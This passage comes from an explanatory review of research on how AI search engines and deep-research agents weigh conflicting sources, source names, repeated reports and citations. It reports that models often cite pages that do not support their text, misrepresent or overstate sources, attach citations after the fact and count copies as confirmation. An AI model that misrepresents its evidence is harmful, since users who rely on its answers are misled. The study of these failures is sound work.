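|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Yes | No |
| Sweetener trade association | Yes | Yes |
| Food-safety regulator | No | No |
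| University health page | Yes | Yes |
| Soft-drink company | Yes | Yes |

The model's answer agrees with Medical News Today in 7 of 10 trials, a win rate of 0.7. Without the regulator's passage, the rate would be 7/8, or 0.88, so a passage's win rate depends partly on the opposing passages. A high win rate doesn't mean the model's answers are correct, because the dataset has no correct answers to compare them with.

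### Relevance counted for more than references

Wan and colleagues tested five models, all from 2023, and looked for passage features that correlated with a high win rate. In four of them, the best predictor was how closely the passage matched the question in meaning, even though every passage had already passed a filter for relevance. Sharing a long phrase with the question also helped, but less. Reading level and range of vocabulary made no difference. GPT-4 was the exception on closeness in meaning, but its result comes from only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models.

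The researchers then edited the passages on the "yes" side and ran the trials again. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage. Compared with this control, edits that made a passage more relevant raised its win rate substantially. One of these edits only added an opening line, "The following text is about the question", followed by the question. Style edits, such as adding scientific references, making the tone more neutral, or making the text sound more confident or more technical, had no effect or lowered the win rate.

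The opening line is the most informative of these edits because it adds no evidence. Another relevance edit inserted a sentence that stated the answer outright, such as a claim that making a bottle of water takes more water than the bottle holds. This edit is harder to interpret, because a reader might reasonably give more weight to a page that makes its claim clearly.

The experiment suggests that scholarly-looking references didn't sway these models, but it doesn't show whether they would distinguish a passage reporting a large trial from one reporting an anecdote. Claude Instant added the references under an instruction to leave the underlying content unchanged, so they provided no real evidence and may have been made up. A careful reader would have ignored them too.

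If newer models behave the same way, a page that closely matches the question has two advantages. The search is more likely to return it, as Chen and Koudas found for commercial pages, and the model's answer is then more likely to agree with it.

Unlike an AI search engine, the model in this test received passages without their sources and couldn't answer "it depends". Some of the conflicts in the dataset call for that answer. For example, one passage on whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics warns about erythritol, while the other recommends xylitol, and both could be right.

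Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up is *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), which used 1,635 yes-or-no questions gathered in much the same way, with about nine passages for each. The four models tested include Qwen3-32B and a version of Gemini 2.5. Naphade tested the number, order and repetition of passages, but not references or tone, so we don't know whether newer models still ignore references and tone. Given evidence from both sides, the models changed their initial answer on only 10% to 22% of the questions. A model's prior beliefs may therefore matter more in practice than they did in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, who told their models to use only the passages.

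### What changes when the model sees a name

In AI search, the model usually knows which website a page comes from. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measures the effect of this information using 7,440 conflicts about fictional people, places and organisations, so that no model could already know the answer. In each conflict, two tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts. They tested 13 models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

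Their measure is the change in the model's probability for answer A when the sources appear:

$$SP=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

If a model gives answer A a 50% chance when the sources are unnamed, and 62% when A comes from a civil registry and answer B from a social media account, the registry's advantage is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any bias towards A that is unrelated to the sources.

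All 13 models favoured a table with any source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media accounts, and 11 of the 13 placed both institutional sources above both individual ones. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers added it as an option, although nothing in the tables could settle the conflict.

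None of the four types is a company, so the study doesn't show how a model would weigh a pesticide regulator against the pesticide's manufacturer. The models are also older and mostly smaller than those behind today's leading AI search engines.

#### Names that outweigh content

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six developers by giving them pairs of articles with the same content, labelled with the names of different real sources, and asking which was better. Some of the preferences make sense. For example, models chose papers labelled as from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time on health, but only 19% of the time on computer vision.

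The researchers then showed the models real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and had them choose one article per event. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between the articles, the models chose largely by name, picking right-leaning articles that carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

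Instructions worked better when they told a model what to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer in 48% of cases without an instruction to focus on price and in 70% with one. An AI search engine might therefore have more success telling its model to look for sample sizes or conflicts of interest than telling it to ignore reputations. However, picking an article to recommend is a different task from deciding which of two articles is right, and the models were mostly small.

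A model can also weigh the same organisation differently depending on which name it sees. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the organisation's handle on X. A model might also make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of trusting an impostor with a familiar name. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing confirms that the evidence came from that source.

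#### When models do the searching

In the experiments so far, researchers supplied the texts, but in *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the web. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, handled 4,822 requests to find products, hotels or research papers. Each search returned up to ten results. A language model read each result's title and text, but not its source, and checked which of the user's requirements the result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements but came from different websites. They also moved each result through every position in the list, so that a good position couldn't explain its success.

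Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas, and the models largely agreed on which. In the searches for papers, 11 of the 12 models favoured ScienceDirect over the average website, by 1 to 18 percentage points. This suggests that models don't avoid a major research publisher once they have found its pages, which is somewhat reassuring for contested technical questions.

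The table shows how often models chose the worse item when one item in a pair met one more requirement than the other. It includes only cases in which a model chose exactly one of the two. Each figure is the median across models and areas.

| Website of the worse item | Website of the better item | Worse item chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

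These percentages don't prove that the names were responsible, because the researchers classified websites as favoured or avoided from the models' choices in the same runs. The favoured websites may have had better items in ways that the list of requirements missed. Two further tests separated the effect of the name from the quality of the item. In the first, hiding names and addresses narrowed the gap between favoured and avoided websites, and most of this effect came from the web address alone. In the second, the researchers swapped the names and addresses within pairs of equally good results. Models chose the same research paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a favoured website, and the same product 19 to 65 points more often.

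#### Where the preference comes from and what reduces it

Song and colleagues also tested how such preferences could arise. They trained three small models on pairs of products labelled with the names of invented retailers, rewarding the models for choosing the better product. When one retailer had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that retailer 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. When it had the better product in half of the pairs, they chose it about half the time. Training on balanced pairs also weakened an existing preference, lowering Amazon's share of choices against three rivals from 54–63% to 50–52%.

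A model can learn a rule of thumb from real differences in quality and keep using it where those differences have disappeared. The rule seems to matter most when information is missing. Some models gave a favoured shop's usually low prices as the reason for choosing it, although the listing showed no price. When the researchers added the same price to both products, all five models they tested chose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. But missing prices explain only part of the preference, since Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured shop about 94% of the time.

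Telling the models that a web address has nothing to do with price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap cut the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this adds an opposite bias, which may be false. For technical questions, adding missing information looks more promising. A search tool could show each study's size, design and funding next to its title, so that the model relies less on the journal's name to guess them, but nobody has tested this on disputed evidence.

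### When reputation is good evidence

Song and colleagues treat source preference as something to reduce, while Khan and colleagues take no position on whether it is desirable. That depends on what other information the model has.

If a model is given two conflicting, unsupported claims and can't check either, the sources' track records are the best evidence available. Suppose a regulator is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a forum user on 60%, and their errors are independent. The probability that the regulator is right and the user wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. So when the two disagree, the regulator is right 0.36/0.42, or about 86%, of the time.

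The models in *Whose Facts Win?* were in this position, so it was reasonable for them to side with a civil registry over a social media account. But a preference for institutions shouldn't be absolute. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. They also warn that lobbyists can capture institutions, which is a real possibility in disputes over chemicals, food and energy.

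A source's reputation should count for less when the model can read the evidence directly. The agents in Song and colleagues' study could read that one item met an extra requirement, but they often chose the other item anyway. On a technical question, the equivalent would be trusting a famous newspaper's summary of a study over the study's own abstract when the two contradict each other and both are among the candidate pages.

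An outlet's reputation also isn't equally good evidence for everything it publishes. The Reuters passage on aspartame in ConflictingQA quotes a sweetener industry association as saying that IARC's review relies heavily on "widely discredited research". Reuters' reputation is good evidence that the association said this, but hardly any evidence that the claim is true. A model that trusted the whole passage because it came from Reuters would be accepting the association's claim without good evidence.

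A well-regarded outlet can also misreport a study, for example by presenting a correlation as proof of cause. The outlet's name makes the error more convincing, and the model can only catch it by checking the study. None of the three experiments with named sources includes a case like this. Preferring reputable sources is a sound starting point, but it becomes a flaw when the model trusts them over better evidence on the page.

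### Repetition mistaken for independent agreement

Several weak sources can outweigh a strong one if they reached the same conclusion independently. In the example of the regulator and the forum user, the regulator is right 54% of the time when five users independently disagree with it, but only 44% of the time when six do. If five of those six copied the other one, they add no evidence, and the probability that the regulator is right is still 86%, as it was against one user.

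Models are bad at distinguishing a repeated claim from one with more supporters. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from the same social media account. The repetition shifted the models' preference towards the social media account by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 models then favoured it. When a single table named two different accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6 points.

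Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Combining extra training with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect by more than three-quarters in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

Naphade found a similar effect with real web passages. He gave models up to ten passages that opposed their initial answer, either all different or all rewordings of a single one. The different passages changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and the rewordings in 70% to 76%. The effect was weaker when the model had already seen a passage from each side, and for the largest model, different passages then had more influence than rewordings. A search that returns both sides of a contested question may therefore offer some protection against repetition.

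#### Telling the model that the reports are copies

For *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) wrote false claims about invented people and attributed them to invented news outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 such claims as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
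|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. The note had a very strong effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the small rise in its acceptance rate from one report to three could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36% when a note identified the reports as rewrites of one story. A publisher who rewords the same article for several websites, as a GEO firm might, could therefore get even the most careful of the four models to accept a claim.

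The models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones, so they had little besides the reports to judge by. In this test, copies of a report were no more convincing when they carried the names of well-known news outlets. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer of the claims when the three identical reports supposedly came from Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC.

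Copying is common in real news. In a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The copies usually resulted from news agency stories, shared ownership or syndication, and a few were reprinted press releases. The real share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles and the detection method compares wording, so it can miss reworded copies. In a separate test, it missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

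#### Several papers from one trial

The same problem is harder to spot in science, because one clinical trial can produce several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate studies. In one example, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model first saw the main report of the STRIVE trial, and then either a later analysis of the same trial or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

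When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the two additions was independent, it answered correctly every time, for this drug and two other treatments. But when they asked it to assess the evidence as a whole, it counted the later analysis of the same trial as independent confirmation in all 15 attempts. It handled exact repeats correctly, so the problem was with papers that looked different but drew on the same trial.

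Telling the model to group papers by trial reduced this error from 8 of 10 attempts to none in tests on two other treatments, but made no difference with two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. The evidence comes from only a handful of treatments, and the researchers gave the model the trial identifiers with the instruction. An AI search engine would have to work out which papers come from the same trial.

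#### Why counting each source once isn't enough

Telling a model to count each source only once sounds like an obvious solution. But reports from one source can still contain some new information. If the errors of $k$ reports follow a normal distribution with equal variance, and each pair of errors has the correlation $\rho$, the reports are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three exact copies ($\rho=1$) are worth one report, and three fully independent reports ($\rho=0$) are worth three. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.5.

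*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested the instruction to count only the first report from each source, using puzzles with simulated evidence. Each puzzle had two sources with three reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 followed the instruction almost perfectly. This made their probability estimates worse when errors in a source's reports were independent, because they were ignoring two-thirds of the evidence. The instruction helped a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when the reports were exact copies and hurt it when their errors were independent.

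The puzzles specified how strongly the reports depended on each other, which web pages never do. A follow-up to the French sweetener study by the same team, covering the same participants with several more years of cancer diagnoses, would deserve more weight than another news article about the study but less than a new study of different people.

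## Whether the answer reflects the dispute and the citations support it

After a model weighs its sources, it writes the answer, and the engine attaches links. A link may lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence it's attached to. Even if every link supports its sentence, the answer may leave out half of the dispute.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is an early audit of how well the links in AI search engines' answers support the text. The researchers sent 1,450 queries each to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and had 34 people check the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision). Precision was lower on debate topics (70.3%) than on questions with a short factual answer (77.4%).

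Bing Chat had the highest citation precision, at 89.5%, partly because it copied so much from the pages it cited. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question.

### Two tables for every answer

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fuller check that also covers pages an answer could have cited but didn't. It splits an answer into statements and builds two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. The first table records which sources each statement cites. A language model reads the sources and fills in the second table, which records which sources support each statement, whether or not the answer cites them there.

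Here are both tables combined for an invented answer to "Why is aspartame dangerous?"

| Statement | WHO press release | Health website | Newspaper | Trade association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. IARC calls aspartame possibly carcinogenic | Supports | Cited, supports | Supports | – |
| 2. The human evidence mainly concerns liver cancer | Supports | Cited | – | – |
| 3. A French study found more cancer among heavy consumers | – | Cited, supports | Supports | – |
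| 4. Aspartame causes cancer in people | – | Cited | Cited | – |
| 5. JECFA considers aspartame safe within the daily limit | Cited, supports | – | – | Supports |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that lead to a supporting page. Citation thoroughness is the share of all the possible supporting citations that the answer includes. If $C_{ij}$ is 1 when statement $i$ cites source $j$, and $S_{ij}$ is 1 when source $j$ supports statement $i$, then

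$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}\qquad\text{thoroughness}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}}$$

Three of the invented answer's six citations lead to a supporting page, so its accuracy is 50%. The table has eight supporting pairs, so its thoroughness is 3/8, or 37.5%.

A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it. Only statement 4 is unsupported, so the rate is 1/5, or 20%. The WHO press release supports statement 2, but the answer wrongly links to the health website for it.

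For debate questions, DeepTRACE also sorts the statements by whether they agree with the slant of the question. An answer is one-sided if it has no agreeing statements or no disagreeing ones. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and the language model also scores its tone 5 out of 5 for confidence. Without statement 5, the invented answer would be one-sided, and the top confidence score would make it overconfident too.

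High thoroughness isn't always desirable. If ten websites carry the same press release, an answer that cites only one of them gets a tenth of the possible credit for that statement, although links to the other nine would add no evidence.

### What DeepTRACE found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected answers to 303 questions from nine search engines and deep research agents in August 2025. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135, and the other 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides of an issue. The table shows the results for the deep research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary search.

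| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
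| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 with search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

The paper's stated range for the deep research agents' citation accuracy is 40% to 80%. The lower end seems to come from Gemini, whose accuracy is 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the results table.

Perplexity's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about six citations, and 58% of them were accurate, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements supposedly had no support from any source. Both percentages could be true only if the accurate citations were concentrated on very few statements.

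The language model that judged support is another source of error. On 100 checks, its decisions had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators, which the researchers call moderate agreement. If half of the pairs were truly supported and the judge erred equally often in both directions, it was wrong about 19% of the time, and an engine with perfect citations would score only about 81%. The large differences between engines are probably real, but the study can't show how far GPT-5 deep research's citations are from perfect.

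### Citations in 2026 systems

In newer systems, links rarely fail, but the cited pages often don't support the text. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models as deep research agents in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in the text in only 39% to 77% of cases. For GPT-5.4, the share of working links rounded to 100%, and 94% of links were on topic, but only 48% led to a page that supported the facts.

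That fact check may be too strict. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Extra searches may help a model find an official assessment, but they also give it more material that it can mix up.

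*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant data on contested technical questions. The researchers gave ten models 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums where good answers require expertise and companies have an interest in what people believe. In 30.6% of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, the model's text misrepresented the source. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model.

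The models that chose better sources didn't necessarily represent them more accurately. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, but only 8.0% were of an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% were of an unsuitable type. Company websites supplied about 21% of the citations for every model, and research papers supplied 8.8% overall.

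Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages, and forums were especially likely to block them. Official documents are often long, and a checker that overlooks the relevant passage would count a sound citation as a failure. GPT-5's measured error rate may therefore be somewhat too high.

Error rates are much lower for simple facts. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna about facts that had recently changed, such as which club a footballer plays for, and 2.6% of its answers cited a page that contradicted them. This test is also more lenient, because a page that omits the claim doesn't count as an error.

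When Luna searched, it answered 53.6% of the time without opening a page, using only the extracts in the search results. In one case, it cited an outdated article on PayPal's website to confirm that Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. An official page can also mislead on a technical question if a newer assessment has replaced it.

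Scores from different tests can't be compared directly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which OpenAI's deep research agent scored 78% for citation accuracy and Claude with search scored 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

#### Where the errors arise

A deep research agent often consists of several models that pass notes to one another, and a claim can lose its meaning or the link to its source each time it is passed on. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems by comparing what each model wrote with the material it had received. A model could add something that wasn't in the material, rely on a note without a citation, leave out the citation, or carry over only some of the citations it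 needed.

Models that summarised one document at a time made few errors. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the step that extracted passages from single documents had an error rate of 3.8%, compared with 62% for the step that summarised all of a search's results together. But 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the main model, which assembles the report. About 31% of that model's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were problems with citations. Many of the faulty citations were therefore attached to claims that the material supported.

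### Why counting sides isn't enough

GPT-5 deep research gave one-sided answers to more than half of DeepTRACE's debate questions, and Copilot did so for nearly all of them. But the questions were leading. When asked "why should we ban bottled water?", GPT-5 argued for a ban, and when asked why not, it argued against one. Someone who asks why we should ban something may want only the case for a ban, but a reader could mistake that case for a summary of the evidence.

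Accurate citations don't remove this danger. In the answer against a ban, GPT-5 wrote that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of all packaged drinks. The source may well report this, but supporters of a ban would compare bottled water with tap water.

DeepTRACE's test for one-sidedness is also very easy to pass, since an answer needs only one statement on each side. The invented answer about aspartame passes with four statements against the sweetener and one in its favour, even though one of the four is the unsupported claim that aspartame causes cancer in people.

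A good answer to a settled question should fail the test. For example, an accurate answer about why human activity is warming the climate may contain nothing that disputes that it is. Adding a sentence from a climate sceptic would improve the score but create false balance. To test whether an answer gives each side weight in proportion to the evidence, a researcher would need an independent judgement of where the evidence stands, which the two tables don't provide.

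The overconfidence measure has a similar weakness. Copilot's score was 0.0% even though 94.8% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided, because none of those answers received the top score for confidence. A one-sided answer in a measured tone can mislead a reader as badly as a confident one.

### ConflictScore and hidden disagreement

Checking for one-sidedness shows whether an answer mentions both sides, but not whether it contradicts some of its own sources. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures this by splitting an answer into claims and having a language model label whether each source supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it.

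An ordinary fact check would miss such a claim, because it usually needs only one supporting source. ConflictScore's count is the share of claims in conflict. Its ratio also reflects how the sources divide:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims, and $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$ are the sets of sources that support and contradict claim $i$. Suppose an answer makes three claims. Three sources support the first and one contradicts it, two support the second and two contradict it, and four support the third and none contradict it. Two of the three claims have sources on both sides, so the count is 0.67, and the ratio is (0.25 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.25. Lower scores are better.

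A writer can lower the score by qualifying a claim. If some sources recommend vaccination for everyone and others warn about severe allergies, the warnings contradict "everyone should get vaccinated", but both groups support a sentence that recommends vaccination and states the exception, because partial support counts.

The method correctly identified whether a claim was in conflict in 93.5% of 2,293 test examples. The researchers then had three models write three-paragraph reports on 100 disputed topics from ConflictingQA, using the conflicting passages. The share of claims in conflict was 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered these rates by only one or two percentage points. More detailed instructions raised Qwen3's rate to 56%.

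The measure may partly explain that result. A careful report might state that one agency found a risk and another did not. If the software splits this sentence into two claims, sources on the other side may contradict each one, so an accurate description of the dispute gets a bad score.

ConflictScore also gives every source equal weight. One conspiracy website among ten scientific assessments is enough for a well-supported claim to be counted as in conflict, although the ratio would be low. If every source contradicts a claim, the claim is counted as free of conflict, so the count can't replace an ordinary fact check.

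Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave models the detected conflicts and had them answer again. The second answers were more accurate overall, but the equal weighting caused errors. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages got this wrong.

#### Conclusions that go beyond the sources

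An answer can overstate its evidence without contradicting any source. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) point out that when every source supports a claim, ConflictScore detects no problem, even if the answer omits important limits. For example, one report claimed that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that the cited papers showed it only reduced.

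Their method picks out an answer's main conclusions and searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports or qualifies each one. A language model then scores the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. On 65 questions about AI research, these shares of conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading:

| System | Overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
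| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. When the language model, GPT-5, flagged a conclusion as materially misleading, a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time. GPT-5 may also have favoured the writing of OpenAI's other models, which did best.

One likely cause is that models don't open most of the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A search extract may contain a paper's headline result but not its limitations, which often come near the end. Models also seemed to overstate more when asked which of two options is better, because they drop qualifications to justify a choice.

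### A supporting page may not be the origin

Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and links to a page that confirms it. The link is correct, but the model had almost certainly learned the answer in training. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page influenced what the model wrote. A correctly cited page supports the statement but may not have influenced it.

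Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model built to cite documents, added citations after the fact. They took short phrases from its answers, inserted them into other documents, and asked the questions again. When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. This suggests that the model sometimes chose citations by matching words. It doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the researchers had planted the matching phrase.

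The two kinds of citation look identical from the outside, so *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines the internal workings of a small Llama model to find what makes it add a link.

The distinction matters more to someone studying how engines choose their evidence than to a reader checking a fact, who needs only a supporting page. If a model reproduces a trade association's claim from its training data and then cites a university page that agrees, counting citations would attribute the claim to the university. The real source might also be a search result that the answer used but didn't cite, as Amani and colleagues found for some claims.

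Finding a claim's number on a page doesn't establish that the claim came from that page. Many pages about aspartame contain the number 40, for example, but only some of them are about the daily limit. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested this kind of number check on papers written by AI agents, and the check accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that named the wrong source or had no traceable source.

A page can also influence the answer without being the claim's original source. *LaunderBench* (2026) includes ten false or dubious claims that started as unsourced edits to Wikipedia and then spread to other websites. In six cases, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated its claim. One claim originally had a "citation needed" label, which others left out when they copied the claim.

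Given only the pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o mini treated 7 of the 10 claims as established, and Claude Opus treated 1 as established. Adding a page that explained where each claim came from reduced the number to 1 for GPT-4o mini and 0 for Claude Opus. Adding the original unsourced edit instead left GPT-4o mini at 7, apparently because it treated the edit as another supporting source.

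## How the language of the question changes the sources

Most of the tests described so far used questions in English. AI search engines may cite largely different websites when the same question is asked in another language. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Mahe Chen, Kaiwen Chen and colleagues (2025) translated 100 shopping questions from English into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish, then compared the websites each engine cited for the English and translated versions. For GPT-4o with search, the average overlap (Jaccard similarity) was close to zero in every language, and Google's ordinary results mostly scored below 0.1. Claude reused many more of the same sites and cited English-language sites much more often.

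Some of this difference is chance, because even asking the same question twice in one language brings up only some of the same sites. Some of it is reasonable, since a shopper in Japan needs different shops and reviewers from a shopper in Canada. On a technical question, the difference matters if someone who asks in Hindi gets worse evidence than someone who asks in English.

### Mental health questions in seven languages

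In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews questions about mental health in June and July 2026. They asked 20 questions in English, and also asked three of them in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. They ran each question ten times on each product, five times as written and five times with a request to list sources. The team's annotators copied 15,942 citations from 1,140 answers.

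The table shows the main source types for the English questions, as percentages of citations.

| Source type | All three | ChatGPT | AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and public health | 22.6 | 26.4 | 14.2 | 20.9 |
| Commercial health | 22.6 | 22.7 | 25.7 | 18.0 |
| Academic | 21.6 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 24.3 |
| Charities and advocacy groups | 13.3 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Non-profit hospitals | 11.6 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
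| Encyclopaedias | 3.9 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Social media and video | 3.0 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 1.0 |

Research made up a far larger share of citations here than in Li and Sinnamon's 2023 audit, where academic publishers received 3%. But ten websites received 43.6% of the English citations. The "all three" column mostly reflects ChatGPT, which supplied about 59% of the English citations. A typical answer from any of the products had 10 to 12 citations, but a few of ChatGPT's had about a hundred.

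The commercial share of citations was highest for questions about medication, at 33.7%, with many links to drugs.com and GoodRx. For questions about how well a treatment works, 56.9% of citations were to academic sources. This is encouraging because "How effective is exposure therapy for OCD?" is much closer to a contested technical question than "What medications are there for anxiety?" The medication figure is less certain than it looks, because ChatGPT's ten longest answers were all about medication or treatment guidelines, and a few very long lists can change a percentage a lot. Still, the ranking of question types stayed the same when the researchers left out any one annotator's data.

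Asking for sources changed each source type's share by at most about two percentage points. The choice of product or API mattered more. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the same questions to the developers' APIs, the commercial share fell to 12.2%, and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini cited no commercial health sites in English.

#### Fewer citations, and sometimes none

On the three translated questions, answers averaged 12.3 citations in English and 9.2 in the other languages, ranging from 7.1 in Twi to 11.2 in Spanish. Perplexity's citation count hardly varied by language. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 citations in English and 4.3 in Twi, and gave no sources in 10 of its 30 Twi answers and 7 of its 30 Japanese ones. AI Overviews gave none in 9 of its 30 Hindi answers. The true rates of answers without sources may be higher, because annotators were told to rerun a question up to five times if the answer had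 none.

The Japanese failures may have happened because ChatGPT answered those questions without searching. In the API test, gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only 12.1% of the prompts that didn't ask for sources. A shortage of web pages can't explain the failures, since there are many pages in Japanese.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how many citations suited the reader's language. They counted pages on the national domain of a country where people speak the language, such as .jp for Japanese. In a broader count, they added pages on other domains whose web addresses indicated that language.

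| Language of the question | National domain | National domain or language marked in the address |
|---|---|---|
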